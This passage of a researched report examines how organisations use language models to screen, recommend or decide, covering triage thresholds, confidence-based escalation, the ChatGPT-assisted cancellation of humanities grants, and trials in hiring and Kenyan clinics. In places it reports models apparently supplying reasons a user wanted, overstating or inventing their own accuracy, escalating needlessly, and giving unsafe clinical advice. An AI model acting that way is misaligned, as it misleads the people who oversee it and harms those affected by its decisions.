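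When GPT-5-mini with reasoning was given a ratio of five or ten, the share of emergencies it caught rose by "roughly 50%", with no increase in needless referrals. The paper does not make clear whether this means percentage points. Lowering the threshold normally increases needless referrals too, so a large gain without that increase suggests that the original decisions were inconsistent as well as too strict.

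This fits one of the paper's two caveats, that the threshold does not explain the whole gap. Even at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, perhaps because the tool did not apply one ratio consistently. The other caveat is that nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the tool, because the January version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed the tool's instructions or safeguards. The analysis therefore concerns the model and not the product.

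The original data also allow a rival explanation. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 answers on cases that needed only care at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues took this, together with the missed emergencies, as a sign that the tool favours the middle of the scale. Yamin and colleagues reduced the four levels to "emergency department or not", which hides any such tendency. But their main finding, that models which rank patients about equally well act on different priorities, doesn't depend on ChatGPT Health. Buyers who don't state their priorities get the model's defaults.

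Weilnhammer and colleagues reached a similar result with psychiatric cases. The 15 chatbots they tested put 112 invented cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. The errors were in the opposite direction, with 763 of the 786 wrong answers rating a case as more urgent than it was.

### When the label causes the error

Some of the missed emergencies may come from step five, because Ramaswamy and colleagues required the answer to be a single letter from A to D. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used their own asthma case to test five models, 25 times with a letter required and 25 times with answers in the model's own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and 25 times when it answered in its own words.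 Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it 0 times with a letter and 25 times in its own words, while two Claude models recommended it all 25 times in both formats.

In their second experiment, however, models did better when they answered with a letter than in prose. They rewrote Ramaswamy's 60 cases as ordinary patients' messages and gave them to six models. Letter answers matched the physicians' levels 84.4% of the time, against 78.7% for prose. On the four emergency cases, half the prose answers were scored as less urgent than the physicians' level. All of those had recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours", so part of the measured error came from sorting sensible prose answers into four categories.

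In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of these apparent failures inside three small open models. A simple classifier could use a model's internal state while it read a case to tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly. That information was much weaker at the point where the model was about to choose an answer letter. This shows where the problem appears, but not that the weaker information causes wrong answers, and two of the three models did better with the letter format. An agency would have to test its own model with its own labels.

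Newer models may miss fewer emergencies, though the tests are not comparable. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### Calibration

The 17% threshold from the formula works only if events the model gives a 17% probability happen about 17% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. For example, a model is well calibrated at 0.3 if it gives 200 patients that probability and about 60 of them turn out to need emergency care.

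A score can be well calibrated without being useful. If 11% of callers have emergencies, a program that answers "11%" for every caller is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart. An agency first needs a score that ranks cases well, because it can correct the numbers afterwards. Suppose only 17% of patients who score 0.4 on a model need emergency care. A hospital that considers a missed emergency five times as bad as a false alarm should act when the risk reaches about 17%, so it can set its cut-off at 0.4.

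Yamin and colleagues recommend a similar approach. They found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, although the models ranked cases well. A hospital could have clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, state its ratio, and use software to find the cut-off that gives the lowest total of errors on that sample, weighted by that ratio. It would have to repeat this when the model or the patients change.

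Applying the cut-off in ordinary code also avoids relying on the model to apply it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models of the sort an organisation might run on its own computers to keep files private. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Their probabilities also shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence had not changed. When the researchers withheld costs from half the prompts, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, only 11% to 43% of the time. Further training reduced all three faults considerably.

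### Escalating the middle band

If a person can review the case, there are three options instead of two. Suppose the reviewer always gets the case right (a generous assumption). Measured in needless trips, the expected loss is 1 − p for sending the patient in, rp for keeping him at home, and h for a review. A review has the smallest expected loss when p lies between h/r and 1 − h. With r = 5 and h = 0.25, software would keep patients at home when p is below 5%, send them in when it is above 75%, and pass everyone in between to a nurse.

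The band is only as good as the number that places a case inside or outside it. There are several ways to get one:

- Ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer.
- Ask in a separate query whether the answer is right, using the same model or another one.
- Read off the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer, if the supplier reveals them.
- Run the case several times and count how often the answers agree, which multiplies the cost.
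- Train a small separate program, on answers that people have already marked, to predict which ones are wrong.

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it, but the evidence for this method is mostly discouraging. Weilnhammer and colleagues had chatbots rate their confidence, and 95.6% of the 1,665 available ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots had assigned to a less urgent level. A rule that sent every case rated below "high" to a clinician would have referred about 73 cases, but these would have included none of the 23 emergencies.

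*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several of the methods on 10,705 answers to quiz-like questions, about four in five of which were right. The model's stated confidence took only eight different values and did little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It still looked well calibrated, with an average gap of 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, because it stayed close to the overall success rate. A small program trained on the model's internal state had a much larger gap of 22 points but was far better at separating right answers from wrong ones. At its standard cut-off, it accepted about three-quarters of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right. The study covers one very small model, and nearly all the questions required a phrase from a given passage,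 which is easier to mark than a decision on an appeal.

Larger models also bunch their confidence scores at the top. In *Beveridge* (2026), general language models gave the same maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. No cut-off can separate answers with identical scores, so an agency has to automate all of them or none. The paper's own decision model could automate 76% of decisions at 95% accuracy, but its developers ran that test themselves. Another of their models was overconfident on customer-support requests, a field outside its training. It gave high confidence to 98.8% of its answers, and 88.3% of those were right.

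Asking a model how confident it is has produced its most favourable result in exam marking. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement between repeated runs and word probabilities across seven models and three sets of student answers, and found that stated confidence was the best calibrated. Even so, when the researchers allowed an error rate of 5%, only about 11% to 20% of the marks qualified for automatic release in the best runs. A school could save some time, but teachers would still have to mark at least four answers in five.

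Another approach is to let the model decide when to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked whether to act on it or pass it to a person. If a wrong action costs four times as much as a review, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when the stated accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, reached that point at 91%. Two models preferred to escalate even when the prediction was almost certain to be right. Without the accuracy information, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons.

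GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87% when it was told the four-to-one cost ratio and allowed to reason before choosing. One small model reached 100% after training on worked calculations, but when it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up and its score fell to about 84%. This is the main difficulty in casework, where nobody supplies that figure.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may be a learned manner of speaking, that its calibration may not carry over to specialised fields, and that users may trust an exact figure too much. An agency that wants to escalate cases by confidence should therefore first test the model on cases with known answers and count how many of its errors fall inside the confidence band that triggers escalation. It should also have people review a random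 sample of the cases outside the band, because no one would otherwise see the errors there.

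## What happened where organisations let a model screen, recommend or decide?

In March 2025, officials used ChatGPT to screen American humanities grants, apparently without testing it on cases with known answers or checking a sample of its output. This is the best documented of four American cases because a lawsuit forced the government to hand over emails, spreadsheets and testimony. The other three concern government contracts, repeat prescriptions and health insurance.

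### Humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums, archives and libraries. Expert panels, staff and a council of private citizens normally review an application before the agency's chair decides. The agency hardly ever took back a grant it had awarded. Adam Wolfson, a senior official there, could think of only "a couple" of terminations in roughly two decades, according to a federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

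In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes and grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term his orders did not define. The endowment's staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with DEI and related subjects. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the President's Executive Office, met its leaders and took the review further. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or assessed a humanities project before joining the administration.

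Fox used ChatGPT to recheck grants that staff had marked "N/A". He submitted 1,162 short project descriptions from the agency's database, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He did not give ChatGPT the applications, the expert reviews or a definition of DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how it interpreted the term. His prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters.

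The words "at all" made the question very broad, because almost any project about a minority group relates to DEI in some way. One of the President's orders had asked agencies to list only grantees who had received money to "provide or advance" DEI programmes. ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, on the grounds that the killings had affected Black civil rights, and for a biography of Oscar Adams Jr., on the grounds that he was "a Black lawyer and jurist". These answers to Fox's question are defensible, but they don't show that either project promoted DEI.

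Other answers are hard to defend under any reading of the question. ChatGPT answered yes for projects to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany, publish the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome, and digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, though its explanation mentioned no disadvantaged group. That answer was nearly 180 characters long, which exceeded the prompt's limit, and it began with "This description", which the prompt prohibited. A few lines of code could have detected both breaches and given someone a reason to read the answer.

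ChatGPT's disagreements with staff were a better warning sign. Whenever it said yes to a grant marked "N/A", it contradicted a member of staff who had considered much the same question. Fox could have read the applications for thirty of these grants to see who was right. Instead, he used ChatGPT's answers to find more grants to put on what he called "the road to termination". The staff ratings were also imperfect, since the agency's leaders never made a final determination on them, but they were the only human judgements available for comparison.

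McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is a guess, and the prompt's low bar for linking a grant to DEI would also explain many of the answers. Rerunning the grant descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question would help to separate the two explanations.

### From a yes to a cancelled grant

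Fox merged ChatGPT's positive answers with the staff's ratings to make a single list of "DEI" grants. He and Cavanaugh then turned to the remaining grants from the Biden years, which neither the staff nor ChatGPT had connected with DEI. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox presumed these grants were "wasteful" unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. The table's figure for grants without a DEI label is the difference between the two totals.

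| Group | Grants | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions given to ChatGPT | 1,162 | Fox's yes-or-no question |
| Cancelled with a DEI label | 1,057 | Staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers, combined |
| Cancelled without a DEI label | about 420 | Awarded under Biden and not judged to fit the new priorities |
| All cancelled | 1,477 | |
| Kept | about 40 | Mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington |

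The 1,057 grants include those that staff had rated as connected with DEI, so ChatGPT did not flag all of them. More than a quarter of the cancelled grants were never on the DEI list.

Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chair, was the person with the legal authority to refuse. He received a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale", but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the entries. On 1 April he emailed Fox to recommend sparing grants where the rationale showed no connection with DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation.

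They did let McDonald and Wolfson propose keeping grants for projects about the American Revolution, or ones whose cancellation "would not reflect well" on the administration. Grants with a DEI label could not qualify. Fox then sent the termination notices from an address outside the agency's official email system. The notices ended with McDonald's name, which he had not typed himself.

McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not accept this, partly because McDonald couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others had not. When lawyers showed him examples from the spreadsheet, he disagreed with several of ChatGPT's reasons. In one example, ChatGPT had said that a project to digitise old medical books with paper flaps was connected with DEI because it would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant.

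Formally, this was decision support for an official with decades of institutional knowledge and the power to say no. He objected the day before most of the notices went out, but it made no difference. The process would still have passed an audit that checked only for an authorised person's name on each letter.

It is less clear how much ChatGPT changed the outcome. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", and Cavanaugh testified that the two of them had read the project descriptions. But the government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. He may have accepted whatever ChatGPT returned, or he may have wanted to cancel the grants anyway.

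There is some evidence for the second reading, that ChatGPT may have done more to supply reasons for the cancellations than to select the grants. Before he met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He says he later discarded this list. Under oath, he also defended ChatGPT's answer on a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, which he described as "inherently related to DEI". He and Cavanaugh also cancelled nearly all the grants without a DEI label, so many of the labelled ones might well have been cancelled anyway.

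### What the court decided about ChatGPT

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds: the government had violated the First Amendment by penalising grantees for a viewpoint, it had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and DOGE had no legal authority to decide which grants to end.

*Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported that government lawyers had defended the cancellations as lawful steps to carry out the President's directives and reduce spending. They also argued that any classifying of grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT, not the government. Judge McMahon rejected that distinction, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to a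 lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented case citations in a brief, an excuse courts have not accepted.

However, the ruling does not bar agencies from using language models to classify grants. The government would still have acted without authority and penalised a viewpoint if Fox had labelled every grant by hand. McMahon listed many of ChatGPT's mistakes, but held that the accuracy of its labels did not matter, because the government had acted on what it believed the grants expressed.

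A separate case supports this reading, in which University of California researchers sued over cancelled grants from the humanities endowment and the National Science Foundation. The university's lawyers said that the agencies had searched applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change", which can be done without a language model. A federal appeals court found that those cancellations, too, had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

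The model's wording did matter for the plaintiffs' equal protection claim. They could quote reasons in the government's own spreadsheet that amounted to little more than a person's race, religion or sex. When lawyers asked Fox whether he had done anything to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by sex, he replied, "It didn't matter. We didn't need to." A keyword search would have produced only a list of matching words, but ChatGPT wrote a sentence for each grant, and some of those sentences were damaging evidence.

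McMahon ordered the government to rescind the notices and not to redirect the money because of the cancellations. Her order does not require the government to pay the grants immediately, so grantees who win may still have to wait for funds. The government appealed on 6 July. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026), one of the plaintiffs, told grantees that the ruling remained binding during the appeal and urged them to file for reinstatement by 13 July. The council and its fellow plaintiffs have also pursued their own appeal over the closure of offices and programmes at the endowment.

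### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

Also in March 2025, another DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a script to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former members of the US military. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and described it that June. The script sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, to an inexpensive general-purpose language model. The model had to label the contract "munchable" if the department could do without it. Its instructions were to protect direct patient care and to flag work that was several steps removed from patients or that the department's own employees could easily do.

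Long contracts often open with forms, addresses and standard clauses, so the cut-off at 10,000 characters could have removed the description of the work before the model received the text. Even with the whole contract, the model could not have determined whether the department had employees free to take over the work, which a procurement officer could find out with a phone call.

The model also reported the wrong value for many contracts. It listed more than a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. This error was avoidable because the federal government publishes contract values in a database that ordinary software can search. A wrong value matters even if the label is right, because an official who wants large savings will probably start with the contracts that appear to cost the most.

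The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, but it is unclear how many were cancelled because of it. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts had been cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, though officials could have chosen even these for other reasons. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, but the script may have had nothing to do with some of them. The number cancelled because of the script could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly 600.

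Department staff were supposed to review the flagged contracts and could keep any of them. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. The dispute is over how closely the staff looked. A reviewer who received the label, a false value of $34 million and a request to move quickly would have found it hard to defend a contract she had never worked with.

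### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

The Utah case is different because the state approved the arrangement openly and planned to reduce human review in stages. In January 2026 it allowed Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI, under a programme that relaxes certain rules for firms testing new uses of AI. The software uses the patient's prescription history and their answers to questions about symptoms and side effects to decide whether to renew a drug that a doctor has already prescribed.

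Renewing prescriptions is a much narrower task than diagnosis. The state limited the software to about 190 commonly used drugs and excluded controlled painkillers, medicines for attention deficit disorder and injections. The software is supposed to refer doubtful cases to a doctor. In the first phase, a doctor also reviews each renewal before it takes effect. Later phases relax this check until the software can renew prescriptions by itself.

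Reports differ on how often the physicians agreed with the software. The agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests a doctor would have refused. Suppose 97 of every 100 requests are safe to renew. A program that approved everything would agree with a careful doctor 97% of the time and miss all three patients who needed attention. The share of unsafe requests that the software refuses or escalates is a more useful figure.

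Reports also differ on what counts towards a threshold of 250 cases in the pilot. However they are counted, 250 cases are enough to rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If physicians reviewed 250 randomly chosen renewals and found no dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That might be acceptable for a harmless cream, but for a blood thinner it would mean up to 12 dangerous renewals per thousand.

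Utah's medical board has objected to the pilot. The case for going ahead is that patients also come to harm when they run out of a routine medicine because they can't get an appointment, and leaving them out of the comparison makes the software look riskier than it is. But this is an argument for better access to renewals, which the state could also provide while keeping a physician's review. To justify removing the review, Utah would need evidence on what the physicians catch during the first phase.

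### Insurers and prior authorisation

American health insurers often pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their agreement first, which is called prior authorisation. Software can compare the request with the insurer's criteria and approve it within seconds. In June 2025 dozens of insurers pledged through their trade association, AHIP, that in 2027 they would immediately answer at least 80% of electronic approvals that arrive with complete documentation. They also affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review every refusal made on clinical grounds.

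The software can only approve requests, and anything it doesn't approve goes to a person. This is the basis for the claim that AI never denies care. Patients with simple requests benefit because they get an answer in seconds instead of days. Norway's immigration directorate divides its applications in much the same way.

An insurer's choice of which requests go to a person affects how many it refuses. Suppose its software approves 700 of every 1,000 requests and sends the other 300 to reviewers, who refuse one in five, or 60. If the insurer tightens the software's criteria so that another 100 requests go to reviewers, and they refuse one in five of those as well, refusals rise to 80. The change to the software led to the 20 extra refusals, but because a person signed each one, the insurer can still truthfully say that its software has never denied anyone.

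Some of the extra 20 refusals may be correct, because the software might previously have approved treatment the patient did not need. Routing is unfair to patients only if it sends the wrong requests for closer review or if that review is poor. The risk of poor review grows as automatic approval expands. A reviewer who knows that the software has already approved the straightforward requests may suspect every file she receives, and she may have little time for each.

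An older system at the insurer Cigna, which did not use a language model, shows how brief such a review can be. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program checked whether each test or procedure was on a list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna said the system was simple sorting technology that sped up payments. The claims were for treatment already received, not requests for prior authorisation, but a doctor signed each refusal, which is the safeguard that insurers now emphasise.

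A second dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility. Families sued in 2023, claiming that the company used the estimates to cut off payment and that more than 90% of the refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions. The 90% figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and very few patients appeal. Those who do probably have stronger cases than average, so the figure is weak evidence about the other refusals.

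That tool is also a statistical predictor. Insurers rarely disclose whether they use a language model as well, to read doctors' letters or pick out the evidence for a reviewer, so outsiders usually can't tell. Such use would matter because several states now restrict refusals by software alone, and those rules don't cover a summary given to a reviewer that omits the patient's failed earlier treatment.

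### What case reports can show

The well-documented grants case shows that an official with full legal authority can object to a model's labels without changing the outcome. A laboratory experiment could not have shown this, because the outcome depended on who held power in the agency that month.

Case reports can't show how often such things happen, and the way cases become public makes their frequency even harder to judge. The grantees' letters did not mention ChatGPT, and neither did the 27 documents the government first gave the court. Its use became public only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Lawsuits and leaks are unlikely to involve agencies that use a model carefully, and they may also miss some that use one badly.

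The examples in a ruling are not a random sample. McMahon chose the Dutch house and the Boston Pops because they were striking, and the plaintiffs' lawyers also had an incentive to pick striking examples. The examples don't show whether a tenth or half of ChatGPT's positive answers were as bad. The American Historical Association has published the exhibits, including the spreadsheet of descriptions and answers, so scholars could find out. They could label a random 200 of the descriptions using a written definition of DEI, without seeing ChatGPT's answers, and then count the disagreements.

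They would also need to compare ChatGPT with other methods. Fox's keyword search might have made more mistakes, and so might two inexperienced people who had to read more than a thousand descriptions in three weeks. The court had no reason to make this comparison because it was judging whether the cancellations were lawful.

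## How good are the decisions compared with those people make?

An organisation choosing between a model and its own staff needs a way to tell right decisions from wrong ones. It can check decisions against experts' opinions, a rule or what happened later. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

### What counts as correct

Agreement with experts is usually the easiest to measure. Researchers give the same cases to a model and to experienced people and count how often their decisions match. This works well where experts mostly agree, but it can make a model look better than it is where they don't. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' criminal sentences with the judges' average sentence, and every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more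 accurately than judges, although it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

Suppose three judges give two, four and nine years for the same burglary. If answers are scored against the average, a program that answers "five" gets a perfect score, while the judges are off by nearly three years on average. The program's typical answer has some value for defendants whose sentences would otherwise depend on which judge they got. But the judge who gave two years may have noticed something the others missed.

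Checking decisions against a rule works for questions such as whether an appeal arrived within 28 days, but it is much less useful when the question is whether a claimant had "good cause" for a delay.

A later outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the decision, but the outcome an organisation recorded may not be the one that matters. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that used patients' predicted costs to estimate their need for care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, so predicting costs accurately did not reliably identify who needed care.

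### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Another problem with judging decisions by outcomes is decision dependency, which means that past decisions affect the outcomes on record. A bank sees repayments only from people it lent to. If a language model would approve an applicant whom the bank refused in 2023, there is no repayment record to show whether the model or the bank was right.

In child welfare, the agency can record an outcome for every child, but its own decision may have changed that outcome. Suppose a hotline has received reports about 100 children with similar records, and staff investigated 80 and arranged help for them. Within six months, 8 of those 80 children were reported again, as were 8 of the 20 whom staff did not investigate. A model trained on all 100 records would estimate the risk at 16%, but the risk without an investigation was 40%. A worker who sees "16%" may leave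 the next such child without help, because the help given to earlier children lowered the estimate.

An analyst can correct this by training the model only on the 20 uninvestigated children. Let Y be whether someone reports the child again, X the recorded facts, and T the decision, with T = 0 for no investigation. The agency needs E[Y | X, T = 0], the average of Y among uninvestigated children with those facts, but training on all the records gives E[Y | X]. The correction assumes that, without an investigation, the investigated children would have faced similar risks to uninvestigated children with the same recorded facts. If staff investigated some of them because a caller sounded frightened, and didn't record that, 40% is too low an estimate of the risk without investigation. The analyst also needs some uninvestigated cases of every kind.

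Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would make this correction when asked to write code for a risk model. The models acted as analysts building a tool for others to use. The table gives the share of responses whose code aimed to predict the outcome without intervention. In the "purpose described" columns, the prompt included a plain-language explanation of how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions.

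| Setting | Six older models, no guidance | Five newer models, no guidance | Six older models, purpose described | Five newer models, purpose described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare reports | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Extra healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

When the prompt stated the target, the assumption and the procedure, both groups of models reached 99% to 100%. Real analysts would probably mention the purpose, and that was nearly always enough for the newer models.

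When given no guidance, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not correct it in the code in 86 of 150 child-welfare responses. In 63 of those 86, they warned that the code did not estimate the outcome without intervention. An analyst who ran the code and skimmed the text could miss that warning. Analysts may also defer to the model's choices. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

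The test has limits. Zhang and Coston did not run the code. They had Claude Opus 4.8 score it, though its scores for the newer models' code matched a human check in 104 of 105 responses. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic. The job-training data are well known to researchers who study this problem, so the models may have been trained on them.

Testing a language model on old case files can give misleading results, because the records partly reflect what earlier decision-makers chose. Someone in prison, for example, has little opportunity to reoffend. Zhang and Coston mention a comparison on reoffending in which language models generally did worse than conventional models and people. In another, on housing placements, further training on summaries of caseworkers' notes could improve both accuracy and fairness. Researchers can avoid much of the problem with old records by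 randomly assigning new cases to different ways of deciding them and tracking the outcomes.

### Job interviews with a voice agent

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, 67,056 eligible applications were randomly assigned to three groups. A voice agent built on a language model was to interview 40,103 of the applicants, human recruiters were to interview 13,557, and the rest could choose between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, and applicants then took a standard test. In every group a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test score and decided whether to make an offer, so the model only gathered information.

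Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the voice agent and 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter, a relative increase of 12%. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted an increase.

A firm can always make more offers by lowering its standards, so the later outcomes matter more. The share of applicants who started a job rose by 18%, and the share still employed after a month rose by 17%. Both rose by more than offers did, so there is no sign that the extra offers went to weaker candidates. The two increases were nearly equal, so people who started were about equally likely to last the month in both groups, and the advantage arose before the first day of work. (Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% gain in retention among people who started, but the paper reports it for everyone who accepted an offer.) A later version of *Voice AI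 in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

The researchers attribute the gains largely to more consistent interviews, which drew out more of the information that recruiters use. Some of the benefit may instead come from separating the jobs of interviewing and judging. Recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, while the voice agent's interviews were judged by recruiters who had taken no part in them. No group had one recruiter judge another's interview, so the experiment can't rule out this explanation.

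Using the AI interviewer also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases. Recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews as human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian cautions that the technology probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. He took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, which the paper discloses.

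In *Better Together* (Aka 2025), the model had more influence, because its interview reports helped determine the shortlist. Candidates shortlisted with the reports passed a final human interview more often than those shortlisted from CVs alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one comparison and 20 in another. The interviewers did not know how each candidate had reached the shortlist. The smaller gain is only just statistically significant (standard error 8.5 points), and the larger one is not significant (standard error 11.8 points). 75% of the invited candidates never completed the AI interview, and the firm can't tell how many good applicants it lost that way because it never saw how they would have performed.

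### Advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit, but the officers make every decision. A green mark means the tool found no concerns, a yellow mark offers optional advice, and a red alert requires the officer to read the advice before continuing.

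*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Going by the paper's other figures, that is about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits instead of 35, and about 48 treatment errors instead of 55.

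These are large improvements, but the physicians judged the officers' notes, which the tool also comments on, so an officer who wrote down more could seem to make fewer errors without treating anyone differently. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, which makes the model, and others work for Penda.

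A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. It gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, and followed both groups' patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the tool group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

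After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Before adjustment, the failure rate was higher with the tool because the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 329 patients to the tool group and 24 to the other.

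Officers' notes improved when they had the tool, and reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Any effect on treatment failure was probably modest. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided it, which left little room for improvement. Officers also followed the advice in full for only 195 of 1,000 red alerts that an expert panel reviewed, and in part for another 573.

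The panel rated 42 of those 1,000 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a higher rate from a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where a model gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of those visits, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), clinicians who used such a tool fully removed a risk that was in their original notes in 8.0% of visits.

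More recent models can help better-trained doctors too. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 American physicians worked through cases taken from requests for specialist advice, and did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. In all these studies a clinician could reject the model's advice, so none measured what would happen if the model treated patients by itself.

### A model as appeal judge

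In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested a model as the sole decider, though only in a simulation. They gave GPT-4o an invented appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant factors, according to a Washington Post column quoted by the University of Chicago Law School (*AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*).

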